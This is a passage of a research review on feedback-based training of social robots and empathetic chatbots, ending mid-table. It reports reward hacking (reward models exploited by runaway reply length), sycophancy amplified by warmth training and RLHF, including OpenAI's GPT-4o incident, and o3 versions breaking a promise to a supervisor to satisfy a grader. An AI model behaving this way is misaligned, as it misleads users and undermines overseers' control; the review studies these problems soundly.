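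DPO looked better in *E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026), which scored whether the recommended action exactly matched the annotation. Supervised training alone got 43.3% right (26 images), and adding DPO raised this to 55.0% (33 images). In each training pair, the preferred answer came from a human annotator and the rejected answer was a copy edited to be wrong. For example, one pair contrasts stopping to wait for a clear path with carrying straight on. Nobody had to choose between two reasonable actions, as a judge in ordinary RLHF would.

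The annotations are debatable. In one of *SocialNav-MoE*'s supposed errors, the annotator wanted the robot to continue slowly and the model advised turning slightly right, also slowly. The researchers consider both acceptable. Neither study had a robot follow the advice, so neither has success rates showing whether better advice would lead to more or fewer failures.

### When people supply the preferences

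*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a rare comparison of rewards that people helped to define with rewards that came from rules. A simulated robot learned to cross a space with six moving pedestrians, using a fixed set of recorded trips and one of three reinforcement learning algorithms (IQL, CQL or TD3BC). The reward was either a hand-written formula, a model fitted to preferences labelled by people, or a model fitted to preferences labelled by a rule. The rule ranked a recording without a collision above one with a collision. If that didn't decide it, the recording with more progress ranked higher, with a small adjustment for time spent dangerously close to pedestrians.

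The table gives results from 500 test trips for each version.

| Algorithm and source of reward | Success (%) | Collision (%) | Out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, hand-written formula | 93.4 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| IQL, human preferences | 93.2 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| IQL, rule-labelled preferences | 94.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| CQL, hand-written formula | 36.4 | 63.6 | 0.0 |
| CQL, human preferences | 82.6 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
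| CQL, rule-labelled preferences | 95.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| TD3BC, hand-written formula | 82.4 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| TD3BC, human preferences | 62.2 | 7.0 | 30.8 |
| TD3BC, rule-labelled preferences | 90.6 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

Using human preferences instead of the hand-written formula made almost no difference with IQL, helped greatly with CQL and made results worse with TD3BC. The TD3BC result is the clearest case of a robot becoming more careful but worse at its task. Collisions nearly halved, but the robot moved so hesitantly that it failed to arrive in time on 30.8% of its trips.

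Chen, Fu and colleagues blame the subjectivity of human annotators for the weaker results. This may be partly right, but human preferences worked well with one algorithm and badly with another, so the algorithm matters too. The comparison also favours the rule, because the rule ranks recordings by collisions and then progress, and the test measures collisions and arrivals. If the annotators cared about something else, such as not cutting across a pedestrian's path, the test would not measure whether the robot had learned it.

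Human preferences also gave uneven results in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026). People compared 350 pairs of simulated off-road trips and could tick reasons for their choice, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. The researchers fitted a reward model to these answers and added its score to an ordinary task reward. The scenes contained obstacles but no people, so the closest thing to a social measure is how much room the robot left around the obstacles.

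With the task reward alone, the robot succeeded on 67.5% of trips. Adding a reward model trained only on which trip people preferred didn't help, and success was 65.0% or 66.7%, depending on the weight of the human reward. Training the reward model to predict people's reasons as well, and penalising large or jumpy scores, worked better:

| Weight of human reward | Reward model | Clearance | Success (%) | Chosen in blind comparisons (%) |
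|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preferences only | 1.82 | 66.7 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | With reasons and penalty | 1.99 | 78.3 | 67.2 |
| 0.2 | Preferences only | 1.78 | 65.0 | 23.1 |
| 0.2 | With reasons and penalty | 2.18 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

The better reward model improved clearance, success and the opinions of three annotators who didn't know which policy they were judging. It also slightly shortened the average path at both weights of the human reward. A robot can evidently leave more room and still fail less often. But doubling the weight of the human reward increased clearance and approval further while reducing success by five points. A developer who looked only at the blind comparisons would choose the higher weight without noticing the additional failures.

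The penalty on erratic scores may matter more than the reasons. At the higher weight, Nayak and colleagues got the best success rate (81.7%) and the best approval (81.8%) using preferences with the penalty but without reasons. The experiments are small, with about 30 trips per policy, and include no robot trained by imitation.

In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) asked people easier questions. Annotators looked at frames from a robot's camera and answered yes or no to whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger. A reward model learned from these answers, and from a human driver's actions, to rank possible movements. On a real wheeled robot, the method improved the success rate by at least 33.3% over earlier vision-based methods and shortened the path by 12.9%. Its paths were also 26.6% closer to a human expert's. Of the results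 in the abstract, this last figure comes closest to measuring manners, and the questions were mostly about what was safe and possible. Like the Playhouse experiments, *HALO* supports the view that human feedback can make a robot more competent. It is weaker evidence that feedback makes a robot polite.

### Asking the robot to keep its distance

People want different amounts of room, and the same person may want more in a kitchen than in an office. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that accepts adjustable weights for efficiency, speed and distance from people and objects, instead of training one compromise into the robot. A language model turns a request such as "stay further away from me" into weights, and the robot changes its behaviour without retraining.

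This was tested on a real robot, with five runs per setting. The table shows the results when the robot was asked to keep as far from people as possible. The times are estimates, calculated by dividing path length by average speed.

| Place | Distance from people (m) | Path length (m) | Speed (m/s) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 → 1.25 | 2.82 → 2.66 | 0.23 → 0.17 | 12 → 16 |
| Home kitchen | 1.42 → 2.01 | 3.26 → 3.88 | 0.24 → 0.09 | 14 → 43 |
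| Supermarket | 0.94 → 1.23 | 2.31 → 3.28 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 12 → 27 |

The robot kept further away in all three places. Its path became 42% longer in the supermarket and 19% longer in the kitchen, but slightly shorter in the office.

The bigger drawback was the extra time, which SPL doesn't measure. In the kitchen, the robot's path grew by only 62 centimetres, but the trip took about three times as long. When somebody asked for an efficient route there instead, the robot took a shorter path (2.96 metres) and stayed almost as far from people (1.94 metres). It still moved at only 0.09 metres per second, so the trip took about 33 seconds. Somebody waiting for a glass of water would probably notice the delay much more than the extra distance.

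## What do studies of empathetic conversation add?

Studies of empathetic conversation suggest that the weak RLHF result in the simulated home isn't typical. When researchers train a chatbot on examples of empathetic replies and then add preference training, the second stage usually helps a little and rarely does much harm. Reinforcement learning with a simulated user has produced much larger gains, at least as scored by AI judges. Supervised training tends to score best on measures of how closely a reply resembles a reference reply, the kind of measure Chen and colleagues used for their empathetic agent.

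### Adding DPO to supervised training

*Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training alone with supervised training followed by DPO on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The data came from 2,000 descriptions of emotional moments, each with one human reply and several from language models. Human raters had scored every reply from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). In one description, a takeaway bag splits and someone's tacos fall on the ground. The human reply, which began "NOT THE TACOS!!!!", got a 1, and GPT-4's more conventional apology got a 3.

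GPT-4o then wrote more empathetic versions of either the human replies or its own first attempts. The small models learned to reproduce good replies, then trained with DPO on pairs that matched each original reply with GPT-4o's improved version. Xie and colleagues call this second stage RLHF, but the human ratings only helped to decide which replies went into the pairs. The pairs built from GPT-4o's own replies used no human ratings.

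An AI judge compared each trained model's replies with those of the same model before training. The table shows how often the trained model won, averaged over 14 versions of the training data.

| Model and judge | Supervised only (%) | Supervised, then DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by GPT-4o | 70.7 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.6 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B, judged by GPT-4o | 87.6 | 92.2 |
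| Mistral 7B, judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.7 | 98.2 |

Adding DPO raised the win rate in 47 of the 56 comparisons. In the worst of the other nine, it lowered the win rate from 92.4% to 83.6%. Some of the benefit may come from the extra data, since the DPO models were trained on more of GPT-4o's writing. For Llama, the choice of judge changed the win rate more than DPO did. The same supervised models won 71% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 95% with Gemini. The researchers didn't test any other abilities or have people judge the trained models.

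In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from DPO. They trained three small models on 3,118 Reddit posts by people seeking mental health support. GPT-4.1 combined the comments under each post into a preferred reply. For DPO, it also wrote a deliberately bad reply, such as one that dismissed the poster's feelings. A program then measured what share of each model's suggestions closely matched those in the preferred replies to similar posts.

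For Qwen3 4B, this share rose from 0.30 to 0.47 with supervised training and to 0.48 with DPO. For Gemma 4 E4B, it rose from 0.32 to 0.50 with supervised training and did not change with DPO. MediPhi, a medical model, started at 0.46 and barely changed at either stage. DPO may have added little because the rejected replies were so bad. A model trained on the preferred replies would rarely dismiss somebody's feelings anyway, so making such replies even rarer hardly changes what it writes.

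There is less evidence on DPO with human preferences. *LLUMI* (2026) trained a model on feedback from online communities, then used additional human preferences in a second round of DPO. The second round modestly improved empathy and connection.

### Resembling people or helping them

A chatbot can become less supportive as it becomes more like a human supporter. In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three models on emotional support conversations between people, comparing supervised training with several kinds of reinforcement learning, including their own method, RAPO.

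RAPO trains a chatbot with AI feedback. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each one. Another language model ranks the replies based on these reactions and explains what is wrong with the bad ones. Training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the higher-ranked replies. It also shows the chatbot the criticism of its worst reply and teaches it to write more like it would after reading that criticism, even when the criticism isn't there.

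The first number in each cell below is a score from 1 to 5 for emotional support, on a benchmark that simulates the user's inner reactions. The number in brackets measures how similar the model's replies are to the human supporters'.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 (85.67) | 2.59 (84.42) | 2.99 (85.47) |
| Supervised | 1.58 (85.85) | 1.54 (85.89) | 1.66 (85.84) |
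| GRPO | 2.02 (85.57) | 2.58 (84.48) | 2.59 (85.46) |
| RAPO | 2.27 (85.65) | 2.67 (85.56) | 3.04 (85.56) |

Supervised training gave every model its highest similarity score and its lowest support score. If Ye and colleagues had reported only similarity, fine-tuning would have appeared to win, as it did for the agent in the simulated home. Supervised training did help on another benchmark, where Qwen2.5's score for human-like replies rose from 0.96 to 2.02 out of 4.

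The training examples may be part of the problem, since many of the human replies are stock phrases, such as saying sorry to hear the news. But keeping only the turns that seemed to affect the person's mood raised Qwen2.5's support score after supervised training only from 1.58 to 1.72.

The table is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it first appears. RAPO improved on the untrained models by only 0.05 to 0.17 points, and ordinary GRPO made all three slightly or considerably worse. In a small human evaluation of 50 conversations, people preferred RAPO 42% of the time and a competing reinforcement learning method 24% of the time, and the rest were ties. This evaluation didn't include the supervised models.

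Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo-N1* that supervised training also made a larger model less empathetic. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a mixture of companionship, role-play and general data, then used reinforcement learning to produce a companion chatbot called Echo-N1. An AI judge preferred the original model's empathetic replies to the supervised version's 64.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it preferred Echo-N1's replies to the original model's 79.9% of the time. Only 4.45% of the supervised data was high-quality companionship conversation, so the result is better evidence that the mixture was badly chosen than that supervised training generally reduces empathy.

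The judge's choices are also hard to place on a single scale. From these two win rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that Echo-N1 would beat the supervised version about 88% of the time, but it won only 65.9%. The judge may therefore have applied different criteria depending on which two replies it was comparing.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a chatbot to improve the mood of a simulated person over a whole conversation. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the person, with a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. In one scenario, the simulated person wants sincere praise and to feel that whoever they are talking to is determined to support them.

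After each reply, the simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes its next message in the corresponding mood. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

Wang, Ma and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the score follows from explicit reasoning steps. But it is still AI feedback, since no program can check whether a reply ought to have cheered somebody up.

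They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios with PPO or GRPO. Some versions had to write out their thoughts before each reply. The best version used PPO with this thinking step, and its average final emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood (a score below 10) fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chat, which the training scenarios didn't focus on, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

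Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, but the researchers didn't fine-tune a copy on empathetic conversations as a supervised comparison. *RLVER* therefore shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a chatbot's score with a simulated user, but not that it works better than training the chatbot to copy good conversations.

Training with a more demanding and reserved simulated user didn't help. This user accepted 33.1% of the chatbot's strategies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary one. The thinking model trained with the demanding user scored only 66.4 on the standard test. Even when tested with demanding users, it scored 44.7, while the model trained with ordinary users scored 59.6. This is probably a version of the exploration problem, since almost every early attempt would have left the demanding user unhappy.

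Training also shifted the chatbot strongly from concentrating on solutions towards offering emotional support, with more praise and more attempts to understand the user's hidden feelings. After training on Reddit replies, Chandra and colleagues' models instead suggested practical steps more often and ways to soothe emotions less often. Whether a chatbot comes to favour comfort or advice evidently depends on the examples or the reward, not on the training method alone.

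### Effects on other abilities

The *RLVER* model kept most of its general abilities. The best version's scores went from 77.8 to 76.6 on mathematics, from 26.7 to 28.0 on programming and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions. The instruction test uses requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The PPO version without the thinking step rose from 70.4 to 72.3 on this test, so learning empathy doesn't seem to make a model worse at following instructions in general.

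*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a newer method, CARE, on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Programming scores improved for all four, by 5.8 points on average. Mathematics scores hardly changed on average, and instruction-following scores improved for two models and declined slightly for the other two.

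For *Echo-N1*, most of the damage came from the supervised stage. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model could remember what somebody had said earlier, keep track of who was speaking and use common sense. Its score fell from 45.5% to 29.1% after supervised training and recovered only to 34.5% after reinforcement learning. These percentages fit a test of 55 questions, with 25, 16 and 19 correct answers, so the recovery amounts to three questions and could easily be due to chance. The model's score for following instructions rose at both stages, from 79.0 to 81.3 and then 82.6.

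A household robot needs the skills in that small test more than it needs mathematics, for example when it has to remember who wants a rain jacket. None of these tests shows whether a chatbot that becomes more comforting also becomes more willing to agree with false statements.

### When the judge changes

DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both *RLVER*'s training and its main test, so the chatbot might have learned to score well with DeepSeek-V3 in particular. Huang and colleagues retested the *RLVER* model with three other AI judges and added two benchmarks of emotional intelligence, EQBench3 and EMPA. The table shows scores for the original model and the *RLVER* model.

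| Judge | Sentient Benchmark | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 46.5 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 15.4 → 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 53.1 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 16.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 65.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

The Sentient Benchmark, the original test, uses the same kind of simulated user as the training. With different judges, the *RLVER* model's improvement on this test shrank from 66 points to between 33 and 46. The model barely improved on EQBench3. On EMPA, it scored higher according to one judge and lower according to the other two. The model had learned something that several judges recognised, but mostly in the kind of conversation it had practised.

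Other studies also use the same model in more than one role. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their training replies and then to judge half of their comparisons. *Echo-N1* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help produce the data for its empathy reward model and later to judge the finished chatbot, although a separate reward model scored replies during training. A high score is more convincing when the judge had no part in the training.

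CARE performed well with all three judges. It is based on the idea that people want different things at different points in a conversation, so the reward should change too. Before each reply, a language model writes criteria and sets how much weight to give to understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. Another language model then scores the chatbot's possible replies against these criteria. Feelings tend to come first early in a conversation, and understanding the situation gets more weight from about the eighth turn.

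People had some influence on this reward. Huang and colleagues collected 2,800 pairs of replies, had three people choose between the replies in each pair, and trained the criteria-writing model to favour the majority's choices. When this reward replaced the original one, the *RLVER* method scored between 91 and 99 on the Sentient Benchmark, depending on the judge. On EMPA, it scored 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 38.4 with GPT-5.5. Like *RLVER*, the study includes no version of the chatbot trained only on good conversations.

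Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology then chose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written each one. They chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, *RLVER*'s 24.6% and the reply from another method, MICA, 23.9%. This supports the AI judges' preference for CARE. But the annotators chose MICA and *RLVER* about equally often, whereas all three judges had scored MICA well above *RLVER* on the Sentient Benchmark (79.0 against 46.5, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

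Tests with simulated users can also miss improvements that people notice. *PERM* (2026) scores empathy from the points of view of the supporter, the person seeking support and a bystander. In its own blinded study, people favoured its approach 70% of the time. But when Huang and colleagues tested it on the Sentient Benchmark, it scored 9.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, barely above the original model's 9.1, and with GPT-5.5 it scored lower than the original model.

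The benefits may be smaller for stronger models. CARE raised the EQBench3 score by 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 5.1 for Qwen3-14B and 2.9 for Qwen3-32B. After this training, Qwen3-32B scored 76.4, still below the 83.4 that GPT-5.5 scored without it.

### Reward models that were accurate but easy to exploit

Before training a reward model for empathy, Zhang and colleagues had to decide who should judge it. They worried that annotators would choose replies that they themselves would want. Asking users what they like doesn't solve this, because someone who usually enjoys enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical help when stressed. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer each user's preferences from the conversation and write replies of varying quality. The conversation's original annotator then checked the results.

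Gemini also improved weak replies by rewriting them, but it often made good ones worse, so the researchers left those alone. They trained the reward model on examples that paired the best replies with worse ones.

The final reward model had 32 billion parameters and chose the better reply 93.30% of the time on familiar data. An item counted as correct only if the model chose the better reply with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. When the replies came from a different language model, Kimi-K2, accuracy fell to 69.00%. A smaller version fell from 83.15% to 53.50%. The lower figures matter because reinforcement learning tends to move a policy towards unfamiliar replies.

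A reward model can be more accurate and still train a chatbot badly. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model that gives each reply a single score. It was more accurate than their own reward model on familiar data (98.00%) and unfamiliar data (78.29%). But when they used it for reinforcement learning, the chatbot's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The better replies in the training data were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to reward length regardless of content.

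Their own reward model avoided this runaway length. It reasons about the user, then compares the chatbot's reply with a reference reply of middling quality, and rewards the chatbot only if its reply is better. Using reference replies with WorldPM helped a little, delaying the runaway length from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the continuous score with a yes-or-no reward also delayed it.

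The same thing happened with a second reward, for sounding human. A reward model that saw only the reply correctly classified 90.6% of a set of deliberately difficult examples, while one that also saw the preceding conversation correctly classified only 31.3%. But training with the first model led the chatbot to write natural-sounding replies that didn't make sense in context, so the researchers had to use the second.

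This makes it harder to diagnose the failure in the simulated home. Even if Chen and colleagues had reported high accuracy for their reward model, that wouldn't have shown that the agent could safely train on it. They would also have needed to check what the agent did as its reward increased.

A reward can be useful without matching human choices perfectly. On 166 pairs of replies that Huang and colleagues kept out of training, CARE's criteria matched people's preference 59.4% of the time, contradicted it 29.1% of the time, and produced ties in the rest. Annotators still liked the chatbot trained with these criteria best.

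### From words to actions

The findings about measurement probably apply to robots too, but the size of the gains is much less likely to carry over. Ye and colleagues tested RAPO only on conversation and say its usefulness for other kinds of sequential decisions has yet to be verified.

A chatbot can always deliver its reply, because whatever it writes appears on the screen. Even *RLVER*'s original model, which usually left the user in a bad mood, could hold a conversation from the start, so its better attempts could earn higher rewards than its worse ones. Llama 3 8B usually did nothing in the simulated home, which left far fewer differences between attempts to reward.

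Practice is also easier in text. CARE generates six replies to the same message and compares them. To do the same for a robot, a simulator would have to make the woman react differently to each of six responses. The recorded people in DeepMind's Playhouse couldn't do this, but a simulated user like *RLVER*'s might be able to, for instance by becoming annoyed when the robot talks over a phone call.

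But a simulated user that reads text can react only to what the text includes. If the text says "the robot brings a glass of water", the simulated user may respond as if cared for. It won't object to the robot blocking the television, bumping the table or arriving just as the user was falling asleep unless the simulator reports these things. Someone therefore has to decide which physical details could matter before the simulated user can react to them.

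The conversations in these studies also begin with a person who has chosen to talk, and the chatbot replies at every turn. The woman on the sofa may prefer to be left alone. A developer could let the robot choose to do nothing, but would also have to simulate how her mood would change without the robot. Otherwise, a reward based on her final mood could credit whatever the robot did for an improvement that would have happened anyway after ten quiet minutes.

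Some of what works in conversation could be wrong for a robot. *RLVER*'s chatbot learned to focus less on solutions and more on feelings, which makes sense when it can only talk. A robot can also help physically, for example by fetching someone water, but if it learned empathy only from conversations, it might just offer sympathy.

A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than a chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reply one user finds engaging may seem intrusive to another. A chatbot that misjudges someone's mood can apologise in its next message, and the person can ignore it or close the window. A robot that makes the same mistake may already be standing beside the sofa, and the person may have to ask it to move.

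## Does training for warmth make an agent less reliable?

Training for warmth can make an agent less reliable, even without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning chatbots on warmer versions of ordinary replies has made them less accurate, especially when users say they are sad. Preference training can cause similar harm if judges reward agreement. How much harm either method does depends heavily on the examples and the reward. In one experiment, the harm almost disappeared when researchers changed only the mix of users whose reactions trained the chatbot.

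### Same facts, warmer tone

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's 3,667 replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. To check the rewrites, they compared 50 of them with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

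The test questions had clear right answers. Before the warmth training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

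The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

When a message included a wrong answer that the user believed, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models had error rates 11 points higher than the originals. This is sycophancy, or telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Suppose the tired woman on the sofa says she feels low and thinks a large glass of wine will help her sleep through the night. Alcohol tends to disrupt sleep, but a warm model is especially likely to agree with her because her message combines sadness with a false belief, and a robot might also fetch the wine.

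Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models mostly made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer.

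Standard tests of ability would therefore have missed most of the damage, and they could have missed similar damage in *RLVER*'s empathetic chatbot.

### Was warmth to blame?

Ibrahim and colleagues had no group of models trained on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm versions. The table shows the change in each model's score, in percentage points.

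| Test | Llama, original / warm | Qwen3, original / warm | DeepSeek-R1, original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medical questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the original replies reduced reliability about as much as training on the warm ones, and more for DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss is a form of forgetting, caused by training on conversations unlike the test questions.

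The two controls differ, so this may not contradict the cold models' good results. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their neutral examples were ChatGPT's original replies, while the cold examples were rewritten versions. Their tests also relied more on multiple-choice questions, which give a warm model less chance to soften a correction.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues built 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. One set of responses was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. Training on these examples avoided most of the earlier damage, even for the model trained to be warm throughout.

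But the results on honesty support Ibrahim and colleagues more than the paper's title suggests. The honesty test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked neutrally. Training on warm examples lowered the score by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek-R1. Training on examples with matched tones changed the scores by −8, +20 and −6 points, respectively. Both sets of examples used the same user messages, so constant warmth does seem to have made the models less honest.

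Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test is less informative about warmth because the models were extremely sycophantic to begin with. Llama resisted the user's opinion only 3.7% of the time. Warm examples left this rate unchanged, and examples with matched tones raised it to 9.6%. A robot that learned from the matched examples would still give in to the woman far too often.

### How judges come to reward agreement

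Preference training can produce sycophancy. Judges favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those replies highly, and the policy learns to agree more to raise its score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens.

Suppose that before preference training, the robot agrees with the woman about the wine 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time. If judges prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, its reward under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.41 higher than the correction's. With the KL penalty β at 1, the optimal policy agrees 27% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 94% of the time.

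Training can make a policy less sycophantic even when judges usually prefer agreement. Suppose judges compare ten equally common pairs of replies, each with one that agrees and one that corrects. They prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones, so corrections score slightly higher on average, and a small amount of optimisation makes the policy less sycophantic. Strong optimisation can reverse this if a few agreeing replies have very high scores.

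Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a reward model picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others as the number of replies grew.

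OpenAI saw something similar in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. In April 2025, it updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

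The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this part of the feedback did come from people. OpenAI believes the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released it. A company that tested a home robot by asking owners whether they liked it could make the same mistake.

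### How common is sycophancy now?

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, over conversations of several turns and found that they were still often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but made seven of them significantly more likely to withhold support for feelings that deserved it. A robot given that instruction might accurately explain to the woman how alcohol affects sleep but ignore how low she feels.

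Models also take people's side in personal matters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites a finding that models affirmed users' actions 49–51% more often than humans did. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which reviews research on the subject, reports that they do this even when the user's behaviour is unsafe or unethical.

Some measures of sycophancy probably penalize good manners. In an experiment in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to be more open to the other person's point of view without changing their conclusions. The rewritten replies scored as more sycophantic. A robot that says "I can see why you'd want a drink" before advising against it might score badly on such a measure, although it has told the truth.

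### Changing whose reactions count

If the problem lies in what developers reward, the same method should produce less sycophancy with a different reward. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, 2026) tested this in *RLVER*'s training environment, where a simulated user's mood provides the reward. In the original version, 24.6% of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using only AI feedback.

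They tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly in a conflict. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate at 34–36%. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation seekers raised the rate by about 3 to 4 points.

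This is the clearest evidence that the reward matters more than the method. The algorithm and the starting model were the same each time, and sycophancy increased only when some users rewarded it. The result is a little less clear for Llama 3.1 8B, where sycophancy also rose, by 6 points, in one run without validation seekers.

The chatbots became more likely to clear posters whether or not they were at fault, but no worse at telling who was at fault. Asking for honesty hardly helped. Among at-fault posters, the share cleared rose by 11 points for those who asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

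The chatbot couldn't tell which users wanted validation, so it could earn their rewards by being more lenient with everyone. When Zhang and colleagues revealed each user's goal during training, the chatbot learned to clear at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. A robot trained on pooled feedback from many homes often couldn't tell which people wanted validation. If enough owners reward it for agreeing about the wine, it may also agree with someone who would rather know the truth.

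Fixing the reward isn't easy, though. The researchers tried penalising the chatbot for endorsing people when it shouldn't. Depending on the random seed, the penalties reduced the problem, failed to reduce it or made it worse. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, and they prove this is the smallest change to the policy that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But they haven't trained a model this way, and the method requires a program that can reliably detect agreement and identify false beliefs.

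Shi and colleagues also recommend rewarding empathy and correctness together, but they didn't test this. When they trained one small model in a single run with a reward centred on empathy, its empathy improved but its factual recall and honesty got worse. The case for mixed rewards is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from training without them.

### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users and developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

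The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. According to one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these two goals. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

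| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
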